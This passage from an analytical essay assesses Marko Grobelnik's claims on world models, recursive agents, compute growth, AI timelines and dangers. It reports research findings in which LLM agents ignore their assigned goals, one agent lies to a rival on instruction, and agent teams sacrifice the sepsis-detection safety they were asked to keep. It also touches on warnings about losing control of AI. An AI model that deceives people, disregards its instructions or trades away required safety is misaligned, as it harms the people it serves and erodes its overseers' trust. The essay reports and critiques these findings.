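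There is also a theoretical argument against him. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its choice reveals which goal it is more likely to achieve, and enough choices pin down *P*, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The error in this estimate is at most

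√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))),

where *n* is the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and *δ* is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for 11 sub-goals and 0.07 for 101.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe and whose rules never change, and it gives no useful bound for agents that look only one step ahead. It does not prove that any particular language model has a world model, but it suggests a sounder way to extract one, since Richens and colleagues infer the model from what the agent does, while Grobelnik asks for a definition.

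### Recursive agents and the country-leader simulation

Grobelnik also wants to combine many models. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to take actions towards a goal over several steps. He proposes recursive agents, which would split a problem into smaller tasks, hand these to specialised sub-agents, much as a company delegates work, and improve the result through feedback. He hopes that large groups of agents will show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns nobody designed, and expects this to require supercomputers.

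His example is a geopolitical simulation made with Wolfram Research, a software company. Mladenic Grobelnik, Zaman and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Behaviors from LLM-Agent Simulations*, a paper that Marko Grobelnik co-wrote, describe how it works. Four agents play the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and Germany. Each starts with a military strength of 5 and an economic strength of 5, on a scale from 1 to 10, and 1,000 units of "Money", which the researchers deliberately left vague. A round has four steps:

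1. Each leader chooses whom to talk to.
2. Each pair exchanges one statement and one reply.
3. Each leader describes an action in free text, with no limits on what it can be.
4. A "God agent" reads everything, updates the scores and alliances, and gives its reasons.

In the first version, the leaders had no goals, and they tended to seek out the United States. In the second, the researchers told the American and Chinese leaders to build up their military strength, but neither won consistently. In the third, three of the agents took on the identities and aims of Biden, Xi and Putin, while Germany had a brutal fictional leader who cared only about economic strength. After ten rounds, military strength had risen to about 7 or 8 and economic strength had fallen to about 3 or 4 in all four countries, even Germany.

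The results are hard to interpret. The God agent has no economic or military rules to follow, so the scores may reflect its own biases more than the leaders' strategies. The agents mostly ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, although GPT-4 gave similar results, and the authors call for larger and more controlled experiments. The simulation is also not recursive in Grobelnik's sense, because no agent splits up a task or delegates any of it.

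The paper's sheep-trading game has a clearer result. The researchers told one agent, Alice, to make money and that her rival Bob was her enemy. They told Bob to end up with as little money as possible. Bob tried to make a profit anyway, and Alice gave him sound advice. A large gap in wealth opened up only when the researchers told Alice to lie to him, in five runs of ten rounds each. Alice had to invent the lies, but because she was following an instruction, her lying is less surprising than the agents' failure to play the characters they had been given.

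Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a system much closer to recursive agents, in which a project manager splits a software task among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each already costs $1,445 on average.

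Teams tended to give up more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The same model had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so stronger models don't reliably make safer teams.

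Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main cause on the sepsis task. Coders kept to their own modules, tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix harm they noticed. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker on the news task.

This is a kind of emergent behaviour, though not one Grobelnik was hoping for. His design relies on feedback, but having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system. The study covers only Claude models, and it measures how the teams chose between safety and cost, so it does not show whether such teams can solve harder problems than a single agent can.

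### Data beyond text, speech and images

Grobelnik's last challenge is to train generative AI on the data that scientists use. He lists 25 kinds, including seismic, genomic and brain-imaging data and the light spectra of stars. He says that scientists still process most of this data with traditional methods, and that progress on larger models is slow for lack of data and computing power. He sees particular promise in graphs, which represent a structure in nature or society as a network of connected parts. Vafa and colleagues cite models for protein folding, gene regulation and chemistry, so some of this work was already under way.

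The orbit experiments suggest that representing positions as tokens is another obstacle. Vafa and colleagues had 20 billion tokens of training data, but they divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, as if it were a word. At the start of training, the network has no information that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned only a rough map of space, too imprecise to calculate the distances that Newton's law requires.

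They then tested what would improve such a map, using simple waves instead of orbits. By their fitted formula, doubling the training data cuts the error by about 55%, and halving the number of intervals cuts it by about 60%. At the scale of the original experiment, extra data helped less and less, but reducing the intervals to 128 still helped a great deal. Intervals that are too wide make the predictions coarse, however. Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers worked even better, provided the researchers added some noise during training. These are simulations of very simple physics, but they suggest that more data and faster computers will not be enough for much of Grobelnik's list unless researchers also find a suitable way to represent each kind of data.

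## Where does he expect AI to go, and which dangers does he name?

Grobelnik's forecasts became bolder between 2025 and 2026. In his Oslo slides of January 2025, he predicted only that reasoning would probably be that year's main topic. By the autumn of 2026, he expected people to meet humanoid robots on the street within about five years.

### Reasoning in 2025

The Oslo forecast appears beside a list of three levels of scaling, which are stages at which developers can improve a model by using more computing power.

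In pre-training, they can use a larger network and more text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls roughly in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the amount of computing. Quadrupling *C* therefore cuts the loss by only about 7%.

In post-training, developers can do more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model mainly for reaching the right final answer on problems that a program could check. The model learned to write longer chains of thought, and its score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

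Test-time scaling lets a model compute for longer on each question without changing its parameters. The model can write a longer chain of thought or make several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a program can recognise a right answer, then the chance of getting a right answer from *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.2, ten attempts raise that chance from 20% to 89%.

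Most questions have no such program, so the gains are usually smaller. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers.

The forecast came true almost at once. DeepSeek released R1 five days after the Oslo talk. Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and OpenAI with o3 in April, all of which could reason at length before answering. GPT-5, released in August, included a router that adjusts the amount of reasoning to the question.

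The forecast was also fairly safe. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version on 5 December, the day of Grobelnik's supercomputing talk. It announced o3 two weeks later. These releases may explain why he replaced "multi-hop reasoning" with "advanced reasoning capabilities" in his list of challenges. The three levels probably came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had presented them at a trade fair nine days before the Oslo talk.

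Grobelnik did not predict how the improvement would happen. The same slides list explicit world models as something researchers still had to add, but DeepSeek's model improved greatly without one.

### Do computers get four times faster every year?

Grobelnik bases his longer-term expectations on the claim, made in a slide heading, that "computers are ~4 times faster every year". He asks which fundamental AI problems people could tackle with that much capacity, and what the consequences would be.

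His source appears to be a quotation from Huang on the same slide. According to Huang, Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips, would at best have delivered a 100-fold improvement in a decade, whereas Nvidia had made language model processing a million times faster. To convert growth over ten years into growth per year, one takes the tenth root:

| Growth in ten years | Growth per year | Time to double |
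|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.58-fold | 18 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 3.98-fold | 6 months |

In the other direction, 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576, so Grobelnik's figure matches Huang's million almost exactly if the million also covers a decade.

But Huang credited software frameworks, algorithms and models as well as new processors, systems and connections between chips. The starting point of his comparison is also unclear, since the transformer did not exist until 2017 and nobody was running anything like today's language models ten years before he spoke. Nvidia sells the hardware, so Huang has a reason to choose a flattering comparison.

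Independent estimates for hardware are much lower. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos (2023), in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, found that the number of calculations a chip can do per second doubled about every 2.3 years. That is a 1.35-fold increase a year, or about 20-fold in a decade. Less precise number formats and circuits designed for them can add roughly another factor of ten, but chipmakers can't repeat that gain indefinitely.

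Two Nvidia chips show the same gap. The H100 of 2022 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, and the B200 of 2024 performs about 2,250 trillion. That is a 2.3-fold increase in two years, whereas Grobelnik's rate would give a 16-fold increase.

His figure makes more sense if it includes better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, or about 3.8-fold when multiplied by 1.35 for hardware. The close match is partly luck, because the algorithmic estimate is uncertain and concerns training, whereas Huang was describing processing in general.

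The distinction matters for the scientific data that Grobelnik wants AI to use. Someone running a conventional earthquake simulation benefits from faster chips but not from better language model algorithms, and so should plan for a figure much closer to 1.35 than to 4.

He seems to have given software more weight later. According to a summary by the Jožef Stefan Institute (2026), he said of Nvidia's H200 chip that the advantage goes to those who master the data and software that run on the hardware, and that the race isn't only about speed. The summary is a poor guide to technical detail, since its January headline calls the H200 Nvidia's newest chip, although Nvidia had been shipping it since 2024.

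### Exponential growth and the eleven layers

According to the Jožef Stefan Institute, Grobelnik said at the SDH event in October 2026 that AI's exponential growth will continue as long as at least some key parameters keep growing exponentially. This is a substantial claim, though it sounds almost circular, because it means that exponential growth in only some of the parameters would be enough.

Grobelnik's claim holds if progress depends on hardware multiplied by algorithms. Suppose hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. If hardware stopped improving, progress would slow from 3.8-fold to 2.8-fold a year but would still be exponential. The claim fails if every AI system needs a fixed amount of electricity for each chip, because doubling the number of chips would then achieve nothing without more electricity, and the slowest-growing input would limit progress.

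His description of the industry includes many inputs of the second kind. He divided the industry into eleven layers: rare earths, energy, GPUs (the processors that run most AI), data centres, data, algorithms, models, the model environment, agents, applications and physical AI, which includes robots. A data centre without energy or GPUs is useless, however good its algorithms are. He made a similar point in an earlier comment, when he said that China's chip industry lacks many of the components and tools it needs to compete with the United States on equal terms. Better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips, so the industry probably falls somewhere between the two cases.

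Grobelnik also said that companies add value and make money in the applications layer. Nvidia is an exception, as it made a profit of about $73 billion in its financial year to January 2025 from the GPU layer and the equipment around it. His claim is more plausible for Slovenian companies, few of which could compete in the lower layers. It also suits his own company, which sells applications.

He doesn't specify which quantity is growing exponentially, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports one in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). This is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes in half its attempts. It was about an hour for the best models in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.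 METR estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

METR's results are strong evidence for exponential growth, though largely on software tasks. They also support a slide Grobelnik showed in Oslo, which placed AI at the level of basic human skills and expected it to move on to advanced ones. METR found that models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. But a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length.

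The results give less support to his remark at the Draga study days that tasks which once took months now take a day or even minutes. METR's figure of twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days. Some larger projects have surely sped up that much, especially where people divide the work among many agents, but the figure does not show that this is typical.

### Robots, work and the pace of change

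In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

Blaž Kažič gave an example at the SDH event. He said that the system his institute built for SDH had cut the time for preparing a report from a day to a few hours or minutes. The system must give a source for every figure, and he noted that verifying text takes more work than generating it. If, for illustration, a report took seven hours to write and one to check, a model that wrote instantly would make the whole job only eight times faster, and any further gain would have to come from quicker checking.

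Individuals can change their habits much faster than organisations, since trying a chatbot takes a few minutes and reorganising a hospital or a ministry takes years. According to Primorske novice's *Umetno inteligenco uporabljata že skoraj dve tretjini prebivalcev Slovenije* (2026), 62% of Slovenia's population used generative AI tools in the first quarter of 2026, 24 percentage points more than a year earlier.

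In the television series *Krasni novi um*, which began on 29 September 2026, Grobelnik predicted that humanoid robots would become a normal sight in public in about five years, or around 2031. This forecast depends on both what the robots can do and whether people adopt them. METR's results are of little use in judging it, because they don't cover tasks like walking through a crowd or opening a heavy door.

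Self-driving cars are a rough comparison. Google started its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, 11 years later. Tesla announced its humanoid robot in August 2021, so the same interval would end in 2032, close to Grobelnik's date. But Waymo's first service covered only part of one metropolitan area, and driverless cars took several more years to become common even in a few American cities. His forecast is therefore plausible for some streets in the United States or China and optimistic for most others. Humanoid robots will probably appear in workplaces first, since an employer can control who is near them. One company at the SDH event, Hiproject, already brings humanoid robots to Slovenian firms.

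The Oslo slides contain a more cautious idea about timing. They describe the basic premise of the OECD's AI observatory, which is that the innovations that will affect people's lives in the next five to ten years have already been published. The transformer fits this well, because Google's researchers published it in 2017 and ChatGPT appeared five years later. However, the premise is much easier to apply in hindsight, because nearly all the publications in the observatory's academic sources will have no such effect. Those sources contain about 200 million publications and add roughly a million a month.

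To find the few innovations that matter, the observatory follows each one from research through projects, patents, companies and investment to jobs and policy. The order varies. In Grobelnik's example of Google's TensorFlow software, media coverage came first, followed by projects, academic papers, patents and jobs.

In his most far-reaching forecast, reported in the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Slovenia in 2061* (2026), Grobelnik warns that "work is decoupling from earnings" as AI and robots take over jobs, and that redefining how people make a living will be a massive challenge. To illustrate, suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If output doubles and the workers' share falls from 60% to 30%, workers still receive 60 units, but owners receive 140, so all the growth goes to owners. Anyone who loses a job and owns nothing is much worse off, even though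 total wages have not fallen.

If METR's trend continued, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a year of work, in the autumn of 2028. The extrapolation is unreliable, but it suggests that limits on software capability alone are unlikely to delay the change until 2061. Robotics, costs, laws and employers' habits are better reasons to expect a slow transition, and Kapoor and his co-authors would emphasise the last two.

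### Six dangerous properties

Grobelnik's fullest list of dangers is on an Oslo slide about properties of AI systems that could endanger human rights.

| Property | His explanation |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Recursive agents can use data on the scale of all human digital content, which is more than people can manage. |
| Opacity | The models suit machines but not people, who get no explanation that would let them respond. |
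| Speed | Machines react faster than people, and computers keep getting faster. |
| Decisions without a human | The machine's values may not match people's values. |
| Unclear accountability | The chain of people and organisations involved is long. |
| Weak robustness | AI systems are imperfect, and stable results are hard to guarantee. |

An OECD example in the same slides shows how these properties combine. A bank employee who is not an AI specialist uses a credit-scoring system. Applicants cannot opt out, the system uses personal data, and it may change while in operation. A human supervises it, but it has some autonomy.

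If an opaque system wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant cannot learn which fact to dispute, and the employee cannot notice the mistake. The bank, the software company and the data supplier can each blame the others. Because the system is not robust, it might approve the same applicant after the next update, and because it works quickly, it may refuse thousands of people before anyone investigates. Human supervision is therefore a weak safeguard unless the supervisor can understand the decisions and keep up with them.

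Grobelnik worries about autonomous decisions, and on his slide he attributes them to a mismatch between human and machine values. But companies usually remove people from decisions to save time or money, and the mismatch makes this dangerous.

Regulators also face what he calls a semantic gap between law and technology. Laws use abstract concepts such as non-discrimination, while engineers need something to measure. If 80 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, but only 50 of 100 in another, a perfect credit-scoring system would make no mistakes in either group but would approve 80% of the first and 50% of the second. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on whether the law compares error rates or approval rates.

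He also says that technology develops faster than policymakers can regulate it, and his slides unintentionally illustrate this. They list GPT-3 as having low autonomy because a person has to act before its text has any effect, but that description doesn't fit an agent that carries out a long software task by itself.

In a press article at the end of 2025, he called the current period a "wild west" in which technology was outpacing the law. This was a slight exaggeration for the European Union, whose AI Act had banned some uses since February 2025 and had imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August. But the act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, did not yet apply.

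### Deepfakes, the magic wand and loss of control

From December 2025, Grobelnik's reported warnings focused more on what people might do with AI. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's summary of his interview with Siol.net, he said that AI poses unprecedented threats to democracy through deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of people) and advanced information attacks.

The Oslo list would be little help against these dangers. A model could be transparent, robust and fully under human control and still produce a convincing deepfake if the person using it wants to deceive.

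In an early case in Slovakia, a fake recording circulated two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result. "Unprecedented" fairly describes how cheaply people can now make such material, but its effect on elections is much harder to establish.

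At Draga in 2026, Grobelnik compared AI to a magic wand that can grant any number of wishes but has no ethics of its own. He said that what matters is who uses it, for what purpose and under which rules. The comparison fits deepfakes well, but it fits the models themselves less well because developers post-train them, however imperfectly, to refuse some requests.

The wand comparison also leaves out harm that nobody intended. In the sepsis experiment, the agent teams gave up safety that the researchers had asked for, and in the sheep-trading game, Bob pursued a profit against his instructions. Better intentions among users would not have prevented either result. Grobelnik's Oslo slide, on the mismatch between human and machine values, covers such cases better.

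At Draga he also said that people once taught computers, but AI systems now improve and learn on their own. DeepSeek's model learned from its own attempts, but people chose the problems, wrote the reward and decided when to stop. How much control people keep will depend partly on how much of that work they hand over to AI.

According to the Institute's summary of the Paris conference on safe and ethical AI, Grobelnik stressed real-time monitoring and the strategic risks of generative AI. The summary attributes the call for international "red lines", meaning limits that no developer may cross, to the conference as a whole.

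Public concern about losing control of AI rose sharply in September. *Svarila strokovnjakov* (2026), a report on the Slovenian news site 24ur.com, describes a warning from a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI that people building AI sincerely believe it could destroy humanity by the end of the decade. It adds that sceptics wonder whether such warnings are marketing. *Delo* asked Grobelnik and Ivan Bratko, a pioneer of AI in Slovenia, to comment for an article on how real the risk of losing control is.
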